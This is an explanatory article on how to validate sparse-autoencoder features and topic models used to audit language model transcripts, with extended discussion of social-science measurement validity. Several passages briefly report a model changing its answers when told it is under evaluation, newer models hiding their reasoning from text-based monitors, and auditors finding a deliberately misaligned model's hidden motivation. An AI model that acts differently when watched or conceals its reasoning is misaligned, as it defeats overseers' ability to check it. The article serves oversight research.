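# Validating unsupervised text features used to audit language model behaviour

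## What are unsupervised text features, and how are they used to audit language models?

Unsupervised text features are properties of text that a program learns to detect from text alone, without a human-written list of categories. The older kind are topics, such as baseball or criminal trials, which a statistical model identifies from words that tend to occur together. A newer kind comes from the internal workings of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These features have labels ranging from "mentions of dogs" to "model is stuck in repetitive output loop". Researchers use both kinds to sort and count what appears in collections of text too large to read. Some of these collections are now transcripts, each containing the text of one exchange or task run by a language model, including any tool calls. An audit is a systematic examination of how a model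 behaves, and it can consist largely of analysing such transcripts.

An auditor might need to find out from a million transcripts whether model B flatters users more than model A. One person reading a transcript a minute for eight hours each working day would need about eight years. The auditor could instead have trained people code a sample, or prompt another language model to grade every transcript for flattery, but both methods require someone to think of checking for flattery first. If B flatters no more than A but has begun to agree with users' false beliefs, the auditor will miss that change. Unsupervised features mark each transcript for thousands of properties at once, without anyone having to choose those properties in advance, and the auditor looks for marks that are more common in B's transcripts than in A's. How useful the result is depends on whether a mark means what its label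 suggests, which social scientists discuss as a question of validity.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, each list has 8,192 numbers. An activation depends on the context as well as the token, so "bank" in a passage about rivers gets different numbers from "bank" in a passage about mortgages. This makes activations appealing for measuring text, but a single number in the list is rarely meaningful by itself, because the model represents each concept with many numbers that it also uses for other concepts.

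A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. It has two halves. In the notation of Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from the result:

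$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation on one token, a list of $d_{model}$ numbers. $W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$ holds one learned offset per feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive values too. The output $\mathbf{a}$ is a list of $d_{SAE}$ numbers that measure how strongly each feature is active on that token. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$ is a constant added at the end.

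There are more features than numbers in the activation ($d_{SAE} > d_{model}$), so without some restraint the network could rebuild its input perfectly and teach nobody anything. The restraint is sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective, which in the symbols above reads

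$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(\mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens in the training data. $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ is the reconstruction loss, the sum of squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. $\Omega(\mathbf{a})$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features are active, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make $\mathcal{L}$ small. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

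The classic penalty, $\ell_1$, is the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf{a}$. As a side effect, it shrinks the features that stay active. TopK instead keeps a fixed number of features per token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK fixes the total for a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. It also estimates a cut-off for later use. Jiang and colleagues used what is, to the best of their knowledge, a BatchTopK autoencoder.

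The training objective contains no term for meaning. A feature is whatever direction helps to reconstruct activations efficiently, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery of some intended structure as a separate question from success at the training objective. Tokens on which a given feature is active tend to have something recognisable in common, but this is an empirical observation that training does not guarantee for any particular feature.

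### From a transcript to a row of ones and zeros

As a toy example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, an autoencoder has three features, and the text is the four-token reply "Brilliant! Add garlic". Feature 1 is the first number minus 0.5, feature 2 is the second number minus 0.5, and feature 3 is the negative of the two numbers' sum, with negative results set to zero. If the activation on "Brilliant" is (2.0, 0.3), the results are 1.5, −0.2 and −2.3, so the feature values are 1.5, 0 and 0. Suppose the decoder multiplies feature 1 by the direction (1, 0) and adds no constant. The rebuilt activation is then (1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. An $\ell_1$ penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the loss on this token is 0.49.

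With activations of (1.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 2.6) on the other tokens, the whole reply looks like this:

| | Feature 1 ("praise") | Feature 2 ("food") | Feature 3 ("legal disclaimers") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ! | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| garlic | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Maximum over tokens | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Present? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows show how Jiang and colleagues process real documents. They take each feature's maximum over all tokens, a step called max-pooling, so that a text of any length becomes one list of $d_{SAE}$ numbers. To count the documents that contain a feature, they then reduce each number to present or absent. The paper is less consistent about what counts as "present" than the table suggests. Its main text requires a feature to be active on more than one token, while an appendix requires at least one. In the toy reply,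 "food" is active only on "garlic", so it is present under the appendix's rule but absent under the main text's.

Either rule discards a lot of information. A reply that opens with "Brilliant!" and then gives the recipe gets the same 1 for praise as a reply that spends three paragraphs on praise, and an auditor studying flattery may care about that difference.

An autoencoder produces only numbered features, so the words in the column headings also have to be generated. Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten randomly chosen phrases on which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it is not. They ask the model for the most specific property that the active phrases share and the others lack. They also ask it to look at the words before the marked tokens, since the feature may depend on them. The model's answer becomes the feature's label. Whether twenty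 phrases are enough for an accurate label is a separate empirical question.

Interpretability researchers usually train an autoencoder on the model they want to understand. Jiang and colleagues instead pass all their texts through a single "reader" model, whether a person or a model wrote them. An auditor needs only transcripts, so they can study a commercial model whose activations are secret. The features describe the text as the reader model represents it and don't reveal what went on inside the model that wrote it.

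To compare models A and B, the auditor computes the share of each model's transcripts in which feature $i$ is present, $f_i(A)$ and $f_i(B)$, and ranks features by $f_i(B) - f_i(A)$. If "praise" is present in 420 of B's 1,000 replies and 250 of A's 1,000, its difference is 17 percentage points. To find what sets one model apart from several others, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest share among the others from that model's share.

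### A comparison of ten models

For their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. The interpretability company Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on the model's layer 50 activations, using text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, eight times the number of values in an activation. Goodfire's interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so no text in the study is longer than that. This limit suits chat replies, but the record of an agent working for hours on software would have to be cut into many pieces.

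Labels existed for 61,521 of the features. Jiang and colleagues think the rest may lack labels because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". That would hardly matter for a study of chatbot style, but it would leave an auditor looking for harmful behaviour without labels for many of the most relevant features.

The comparison used 1,000 chat prompts and the replies of ten models, including Grok-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. When Grok-4 is the target, for example, the procedure finds up to 200 features for which the share of replies containing them differs most between Grok-4 and the other models, ignoring differences below three percentage points. A language model writes new labels for these features based on the replies, then condenses the overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses, each a sentence describing a property that a reply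 might have. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether a text has a given property, then checks every reply against every hypothesis.

According to the judge, Grok-4 offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which ranked second. These offers often came in its closing line. It also asked for context to clarify what the user meant 45.6 points more often than GPT-5, again the runner-up. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking how many have left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned, worked through the possible readings and invited the user to clarify.

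Their headline is that Grok-4 "clarifies ambiguities" more than the nine other models, and the summary of results gives a figure of 20 points. But of the sentences the judge scored, the two closest to that figure are about disclaimers on an answer's reliability and admissions of having misread the user. The short phrase differs only slightly from the scored sentences, but a reader would not guess from it what the judge had looked for.

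Among the other target models, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an affirmation such as "Of course!" 50.9 points more often than the next model. This is about the closest the study comes to the auditor's question on flattery, though it is only loosely related. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used more tables (38.1 points) and produced more corrupted characters (35.4 points). Few people would have thought to write a grader for corrupted characters, so the second finding illustrates the benefit of starting without categories.

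In a similar comparison of instructions, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with or without a line telling it that it was under evaluation. With the line, it gave structured, step-by-step solutions 22.3 points more often. A line telling it that it was in deployment also increased step-by-step breakdowns, by 18.2 points, so much of the effect may come from having any such line at all.

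Jiang and colleagues compared the autoencoder with two baselines built from language models alone. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the models' replies to the same prompt and lists the differences. In one baseline, Gemini then summarises the lists. The other groups the listed differences by similarity and has Gemini name each group. The grouping baseline also found Grok-4's habit of closing with an invitation, with a difference of 46.1 points. Its other Grok-4 hypotheses showed differences of 2.7 to 17.8 points, all below the autoencoder's weakest, at 19.3. Across the study, the autoencoder's hypotheses showed larger differences on average, most clearly when many models were compared. When only two sets of replies were compared, the baselines' hypotheses together covered as many distinctive replies as the autoencoder's, or slightly more.

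Tests with a known answer support the same conclusion. One test used film descriptions sorted by genre, and the other used replies that a model had written in assigned tones. GPT-5 scored how well the reported differences matched the known ones, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The autoencoder's top features averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. Asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones.

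The methods differ more clearly in how many tokens they process. Finding hypotheses in the ten-model comparisons took 3.5 million tokens with the autoencoder, 25.3 million with summaries and 27.5 million with groups. In the simpler comparisons the gap was about twofold, so the published range is 2 to 8 times fewer tokens. The autoencoder method uses fewer because the reader model processes each reply once and the resulting list can be reused in every later comparison, while the baselines must process the replies again each time. These counts exclude training the autoencoder, which already existed, and the judge's final check, which every method needed. That check is substantial, since testing ten hypotheses on 1,000 replies from each of ten models takes 100,000 judgements.

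The 46 points for Grok-4 are a difference in the judge's verdicts, not in feature counts. The features were used to generate hypotheses, which a language model then tested. Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most such steps, so the same model probably wrote the hypotheses and graded them, and its grading could miss a misunderstanding in a hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found a difference above one percentage point, which is a low threshold. Still, this method is more careful than relying on raw feature counts, because it adds a check that could catch a bad label before anyone reports the feature.

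They applied the same routine to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, looking for features that grew more common with each release. Replies became steadily more likely to mention trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they began to end with personalised offers of follow-up. They also used the toolkit to pair features of prompts with features of replies, and in this way found a stray phrase in the training data of Tulu-3.

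### Topic models

Social scientists met the problem of too much text long before chatbots. Their standard tool was the topic model, and the standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA ignores word order and treats a document as a bag of words. It assumes that a collection contains a fixed number $K$ of topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. One topic might give high probability to "pitcher", "inning" and "bat". Each document $d$ has its own mixture of topics, with shares $\theta_{d1}, \dots, \theta_{dK}$ that add up to one. The probability that a word drawn from the document is $w$ is then

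$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

where $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$. The researcher chooses $K$, and the program searches for topics and shares that make the observed words likely. A newspaper article might come out as 70% baseball, 20% labour disputes and 10% everything else. The names are again an afterthought: a person reads the most probable words in each topic and decides what to call it.

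Like a sparse autoencoder, a topic model learns categories from unlabelled text, and these are named later. Topics are based on which words occur together, whereas features are based on activations, which reflect context and can capture tone or format. A topic model typically has tens or hundreds of topics, and a larger share of a document for one topic leaves less for the others. An autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, and any number can be present at once. Jiang and colleagues compared a topic model with their features for finding pairs of associated concepts in internet comments and web text. An LLM judge confirmed that the associations were generally stronger in the autoencoder's pairs.

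### Asking a language model directly

The main alternative to unsupervised features is to have a language model read the transcripts and describe their contents. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, is a well-known example. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done. An embedding model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, an algorithm groups similar ones, and a language model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysts read the groups instead of the conversations, which protects users' privacy. Clio is unsupervised in the sense that nobody lists the groups beforehand, but someone does decide what the summaries should cover, and a property they leave out cannot form a group.

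Such methods produce readable categories at any requested level of generality, while an autoencoder offers a fixed set of rather narrow ones. These methods are less consistent, however. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features recovered the combinations, but a language model reading the collection found them only on some runs, depending on the order of the texts, even with random sampling turned off.

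An auditor who already knows what to look for can label conversations directly, without a discovery step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it and whether it refused. This takes little extra computation because the system reuses intermediate results from processing the conversation. On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.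 The stronger classifier is also a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June 2026, the method has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### What laboratories do now

Laboratories have meanwhile shifted their interest from complete explanations of how their models work towards tools that help with immediate problems. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

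One of Lindsey's reasons, which applies to every method so far, is that as models improve, they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. A reader model receives only the text, so if the writer's suspicion or intention leaves no trace there, the reader's features can't detect it. An auditor would need the activations of the model being audited.

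Anthropic's current tools turn those activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it produces a paragraph of English instead of a list of features, so nobody has to label anything afterwards. The reconstructions recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

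Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led them to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in another language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a staged test, an auditing program with the tool found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model only 12 to 15% of the time, but a program with only other interpretability tools found it less than 3% of the time.

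The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes mention details that are not in the transcript, such as a particular king when the text only concerned his dynasty. Readers can catch such errors by checking the transcript, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, too many to run it on each token of a long transcript, so it does not replace a sparse autoencoder for counting across a large collection. Lindsey nevertheless considers it more urgent than before to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, because newer models may reveal less of their thinking in what they write.

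## What must a text measure show before social scientists trust it?

In the toy comparison of two models, the feature labelled "praise" appeared in 42% of model B's replies and 25% of model A's. An auditor who concludes that B flatters users more is assuming that the feature indicates flattery. Political scientists make the same kind of assumption when they score countries for democracy or speeches for populism, and they have worked out in some detail what a researcher must show to justify it.

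### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, the range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy". The second is the "systematized concept", an explicit definition that a researcher writes after choosing among those meanings. The third is the indicator, any systematic procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves.

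For flattery, the background concept includes compliments, agreement with false beliefs, kind words about poor work and perhaps ordinary politeness. One possible definition is "praise for the user or the user's work that the work does not deserve". The indicator could be a codebook for trained coders or a prompt for an LLM judge, and each transcript would get a score of 1 or 0.

On this account, a measure is valid when its scores make sense as statements about the definition. Adcock and Collier deliberately leave the background concept out of the test. In their example, someone asks whether Mexico before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency, deserves 5 out of 10 for democracy. No one can answer without knowing which definition of democracy the 5 refers to. Evidence about the scoring will not settle a disagreement about the definition. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs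 and Wallach (2021) see the same confusion in computer science. They argue that debates over rival formulas for an algorithm's fairness are really debates about what fairness is.

People who evaluate AI systems often don't state a definition that others could dispute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply the four levels to tests of generative AI and observe that researchers seem to go straight from the background concept to an instrument.

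In a sparse autoencoder, each feature is an indicator, and every text has a score on it before anyone has named a concept. The concept is introduced later by the feature's label, which is usually a short phrase instead of a definition. The label "praise", for example, doesn't specify whether thanking the user for a good question counts, or whether admiring a film director the user asked about does.

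Scores can legitimately inform a definition, and Adcock and Collier expect researchers to revise theirs after seeing how particular cases are scored. For example, some civilian governments in Central and South America won reasonably free elections but had little authority over the military. Measures that looked only at electoral procedures could rate these countries as highly democratic, so some scholars added to their definition the requirement that an elected government have real power to rule. Those scholars already had a definition to amend, whereas an auditor who starts with an unsupervised feature has only scores and a guess about what they measure, and must still write the definition.

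### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Adcock and Collier associate unreliability with random error and invalidity with systematic error, though they note that some scholars refuse to call scores valid if they contain a lot of either.

Sparse autoencoders are reliable in one narrow respect. The same text, reader model and autoencoder give essentially the same feature values every time, while human coders are less consistent. This consistency does not make the features valid, since a feature that responded only to exclamation marks would be just as consistent even if its label described something else. The steps around the encoder are also less stable. A different sample of phrases may lead to a different label, and a newly trained autoencoder may have different features.

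Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". Researchers in psychological testing used to treat a few of these types of validity as separate, and often accepted any one of them as sufficient. The modern view is that they are different kinds of evidence for one conclusion, that the scores mean what the researcher takes them to mean.

Face validity is the easiest kind of evidence to obtain. A measure has it if it looks right to someone who inspects it. Jacobs and Wallach liken it to a sniff test and regard it only as a prerequisite. An auditor might read the ten replies with the highest values for a "praise" feature and find a compliment in each. This rules out a grossly wrong label, but it provides little evidence about replies in which the feature is barely active, and none about flattering replies in which it is inactive.

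A measure has content validity if it covers all of the defined concept and nothing else. Adcock and Collier give an example of a measure that leaves something out. Pamela Paxton criticised several well-known studies of democracy because their definitions included universal suffrage, but their indicators considered only whether men could vote. When she included women's suffrage, the findings changed substantially. A measure can also include too much. Tatu Vanhanen's index of democracy used the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measured the structure of the party system. A "praise" feature would have both faults if it were inactive when a model quietly endorsed a false belief and active whenever a model sounded enthusiastic.

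To test construct validity, the researcher compares the measure with other measures. It should agree with measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different concepts (discriminant validity). Kenneth Bollen found that voter turnout correlated only weakly with other indicators of democracy, and concluded that turnout measures political participation instead. In psychology, the usual worry is that a test for depression also measures anxiety.

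Researchers usually compare correlations to check that a measure is distinct from measures of other concepts, but they have no agreed threshold for how different the correlations must be. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) criticises the comparison for this reason and proposes a formal hypothesis test of whether a measure predicts outcomes related to its own concept better than outcomes related to another.

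High correlations can also mislead, because two measures can agree when both track some third thing. If a "praise" feature and an LLM judge both respond to exclamation marks, they will agree even though neither measures praise. Adcock and Collier add that a very high correlation with older measures counts against a new measure designed to capture something they miss.

Predictive validity, finally, means that the measure moves with events or outcomes outside the text, as it should if it measures the concept.

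*How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs* (Quinn, Monroe and colleagues, 2010) uses slightly different terms, suited to topic models. The table translates them and adds an invented example in which an auditor wants to use a "praise" feature to measure flattery.

| Term in Quinn and colleagues | Requirement | Nearest general term | Example for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
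| Semantic validity | Each category has a coherent meaning, and the categories relate to one another sensibly | Face and content validity | Readers find the same thing in most replies that have the feature |
| Convergent validity | The measure matches existing measures where it should | Construct validity | Coders call the same replies flattering |
| Discriminant validity | The measure departs from existing measures where it should | Construct validity | The feature is mostly absent from replies that are merely polite |
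| Predictive validity | The measure corresponds to external events | Predictive validity | The feature becomes more common after an update that users call sycophantic |
| Hypothesis validity | The measure works in tests of substantive hypotheses | Construct validity in a broad sense | The feature is more common when users show their own poems than when they ask for a train time |

Hypothesis validity uses an accepted hypothesis to test a measure, the reverse of the usual procedure. Adcock and Collier, who call this nomological validation, sum it up as "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". One of their examples assumes that democracies do not go to war with one another. Zachary Elkins found strong support for this belief when he graded countries by degree of democracy, but no statistically significant support when he sorted them into democracies and non-democracies. Anyone who already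 accepts the belief therefore has a reason to prefer the graded measure, but can't then use that measure as independent evidence for the belief. When no belief is secure enough to assume, a failed test leaves it unclear whether the measure or the hypothesis was wrong. Auditors of language models often face this problem because few laws of chatbot behaviour are well established.

### Why unsupervised methods move the work to the end

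In human coding, researchers do most of the thinking before they count anything. They write a codebook, and coders try it on a sample. The coders' disagreements expose vague categories while these are still easy to fix, so the concept is defined by the time there are scores.

Coding a large collection of texts by hand is expensive. Quinn and colleagues had over 118,000 US Senate speeches from 1997 to 2004, about 70 million words. Their topic model estimates the substance of the topics, the words that identify them and how they nest inside one another. Earlier methods required researchers to assume these things or pay coders to determine them. Some of this work is only postponed, because a person still has to find out afterwards what each topic is about and whether its share of the speeches means anything.

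Postponing the work also makes it easier to do badly. People can nearly always think of a name for twenty words that tend to occur together. Once a topic is named "labour disputes", every rise in it looks like a rise in labour disputes. The researcher may also have seen the results by then, and may favour a name that suits their theory. One remedy is to supply a few keywords for each topic before running the model, which forces the researcher to say in advance what the topics are. This helps when the aim is to measure something specific, but it makes the method less open-ended and so less suited to exploration.

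A sparse autoencoder has so many categories that even more of the validation has to be postponed. At ten minutes each, one person would need about five working years to check the 61,521 labelled features in the one that Jiang and colleagues used. An auditor can reasonably leave most of them unchecked, since only the features that support a conclusion need to be valid. But the auditor doesn't know which features these are until the comparison is finished, so nearly all of the validation has to happen afterwards.

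### Four tests on Senate press releases

In *Text as Data*, Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart (2013) validated topics this way on over 64,000 press releases from US senators. The topics came from a model that Grimmer (2010) introduced in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Topic Model for Political Texts* and tried on over 24,000 releases from 2007. The model assigns each release a single topic and, at the same time, estimates how each senator divides attention among the topics. Political scientists care about that division because it shows how legislators present their work to voters.

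To test whether the topics were coherent, people read pairs of releases and rated how similar the two were. The grouping is better when the average rating for pairs from the same topic exceeds the average for pairs from different topics by more. On a scale from 1 to 3, averages of 2.4 and 1.3 (invented figures) would give a difference of 1.1. A difference near zero would have shown that the topics did not group releases by subject. The model might instead have sorted them by something that readers ignore, such as an office's standard closing paragraph. A large difference does not show that a topic has the right name, because the raters judge only the texts and not the names.

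Grimmer and Stewart also followed the topics over time. A topic about a war should attract more releases when there is major news from the war, and they found that spikes in attention coincided with external events. If attention had stayed flat during such news, that would have been strong evidence against the topic's name. But a topic with a slightly wrong name could still pass this test. A topic that collected expressions of sympathy would spike after every hurricane, which would seem to confirm the name "hurricanes".

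Their test of hypothesis validity checked whether committee leaders gave more attention to their own committees' issues than other senators did. A senator who leads the agriculture committee, for example, has more reason than most colleagues to put out press releases about farming. The topic model's estimates showed the expected pattern. If they hadn't, most people would have doubted the measure before doubting this common knowledge about Congress. However, the pattern concerns senators' overall attention, so a model could reproduce it while putting many individual releases in the wrong topic.

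The comparison with human coding was probably the most demanding of the four tests. People coded 500 releases by hand, and a supervised program, which learns from labelled examples, used these to classify the rest. Grimmer and Stewart found that the resulting measure agreed with one they had built from the topics. If the two had disagreed, at least one would have been wrong, more likely the one based on topics, because the coders had used categories defined beforehand. Agreement is strong but not conclusive evidence, because both programs rely on the words in the same releases, so a phrase that misleads one could mislead the other.

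None of these tests would have been enough alone, but it is hard to think of a badly wrong measure that would pass all of them. The sympathy topic would pass the hurricane test but probably fail the committee test, because condolences don't fall under any Senate committee's jurisdiction.

### Is one standard procedure possible?

Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) think researchers choose validation tests too haphazardly. In an earlier review, they found that published papers stated the type of evidence provided for only 9% of their validation steps. They propose a common framework, *ValiTex*, that calls for three types of evidence.

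Before measuring anything, the researcher provides substantive evidence by explaining what the concept is, how it should show up in text, why this collection and method suit it, and whether to score sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. Structural evidence comes from examining the model and its output. For a topic model, this includes reading the top words of each topic, calculating how coherent they are and reading the documents that score highest. External evidence comes from comparing the measure with independent information, such as human coding or real-world events.

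Birkenmaier and colleagues turn this into a checklist for seven kinds of text analysis. They mark each step as recommended or optional, and researchers who omit a recommended step should say why. For topic models, they recommend a comparison with human annotations and list predicting real-world phenomena as optional. Grimmer and Stewart's tests with external events and committee leaders would therefore be optional.

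Birkenmaier and colleagues insist that external evidence cannot replace the other types, because a badly biased model may still be associated with the variables it should be. Suppose an update makes a chatbot flatter users more and use more exclamation marks. A feature interpreted as flattery that actually tracks exclamation marks will rise as expected, and only someone who reads the replies it marks will notice the problem. Birkenmaier and colleagues also doubt that human annotation can settle whether a measure is valid. Grimmer and colleagues had argued in a 2022 book that a strong relationship with gold-standard labels might be sufficient. Birkenmaier and colleagues reply that labels of that quality are hardly attainable for social science concepts, because annotators misread texts and bring their own cultural assumptions.

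The seven kinds of analysis do not include sparse autoencoders. The nearest are topic modelling and asking a language model to suggest categories. Birkenmaier and colleagues also advise against measuring with closed commercial services such as ChatGPT, because the company can change the model unnoticed, after which nobody can reproduce the result. This advice would exclude much current auditing practice, including the labels and verdicts that Jiang and colleagues got from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A complete ban seems too strict for auditors who have no open model of similar quality, but the risk of unnoticed changes is a good reason to save every label and verdict with the exact model version that produced it.

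Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond standardization*, doubt that a standard procedure for validating topic models is possible. They reviewed 789 studies from 2004 to early 2022. Because they searched for papers containing a word that begins with "valid", their figures describe how researchers validate topics, not how often they do so. They found 445 validation methods mentioned in the studies, merged and pruned them to 32, and sorted these into eight groups.

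Researchers with a substantive question about society relied mostly on reading the model's output, which they checked for plausibility in 76.7% of their studies. They judged it against outside knowledge, such as events or theory, in 32.4%, and calculated error rates against a reference, often human annotations, in 22.7%. Error rates were more common, at 60.2%, in studies that aimed to improve the method itself, although they arguably matter more when researchers use topics to make claims about the world.

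To see whether the field was converging, Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues looked at which pairs of approaches appeared together in a study, and calculated the entropy of these pairs over time:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is pair $i$'s share of all pairs. $H$ would be zero if every study combined the same two approaches, and it is highest when all pairs are equally common. $H$ would fall if the field were settling on a standard. But $H$ stayed roughly level for a decade, and separate calculations for the core social sciences and for neighbouring fields showed no convergence either.

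Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues attribute this to the nature of topic models rather than a lack of effort. Statistical tests of fit usually assume that one true process generated the data and measure how closely a model approximates it, but a collection of texts has no single true set of topics. One set may be best for summarising documents and another for following themes over time, so the right validation depends on what the researcher will use the model for.

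The two positions are closer than they look, because Birkenmaier and colleagues let researchers adapt the steps and judge their quality, and Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues call neglecting validation the most fatal error. The two groups still disagree about whether readers can expect the same types of evidence from every study.

The argument against a standard is convincing when researchers are choosing a set of topics or an autoencoder, but it is much weaker once someone reports a number. The claim "B flatters users in 42% of its replies" is right or wrong relative to a definition of flattery, regardless of how many other ways there are to divide up the same replies. People can check it by coding a sample of replies, though they will disagree about some borderline cases. Something like the ValiTex checklist therefore seems a reasonable minimum for auditors who publish figures.

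A better reason for working case by case is that the same score can mean different things in different contexts. Adcock and Collier describe a five-country study of political participation that counted party membership in four countries. Membership has a different form and meaning in the United States, so the researchers counted involvement in election campaigns instead. Similarly, a feature that tracks flattery in chat replies may track something else in a coding agent's logs, where "Great, that works" is often a remark about a test result. Although Birkenmaier and colleagues are interested in a common framework, they also want researchers to revalidate a measure each time they apply it in a new context.

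### Discovery and measurement

How much evidence a feature needs also depends on whether the auditor is using it to discover a category worth studying or to measure how often that category occurs. Noticing that some of B's replies praise terrible poems is a discovery, while the 42% is a measurement.

In *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use a similar distinction to explain why the evidence on them is so mixed. The disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept beforehand. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy, classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether the concept was present worked better than using the autoencoder.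 Peng and colleagues think this should be expected, since a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

The encouraging results come from tasks that aim to discover a concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. The concept can be familiar, since a researcher who knows what surprise is may still not have guessed that it predicts clicks. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also finds that most criticism of sparse autoencoders does not undermine their comparative advantage in discovering concepts over detecting them.

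Unsupervised features can give auditors ideas about what to look for, but auditors have reason to be cautious about using them for counts. Deciding whether each of 1,000 replies is flattering means detecting a known concept, even if a feature first suggested that concept.

The standards differ because mistakes have different consequences. If an auditor uses a feature with a misleading label for discovery, the result is a bad hypothesis, which a proper test can then reject with only some time wasted. A feature used for discovery can also miss most examples of a behaviour and still be useful, because a few clear ones are enough for someone to notice it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* therefore generates hypotheses and then tests them, as Jiang and colleagues did. When the feature count is itself the reported result, no later step can catch the error.

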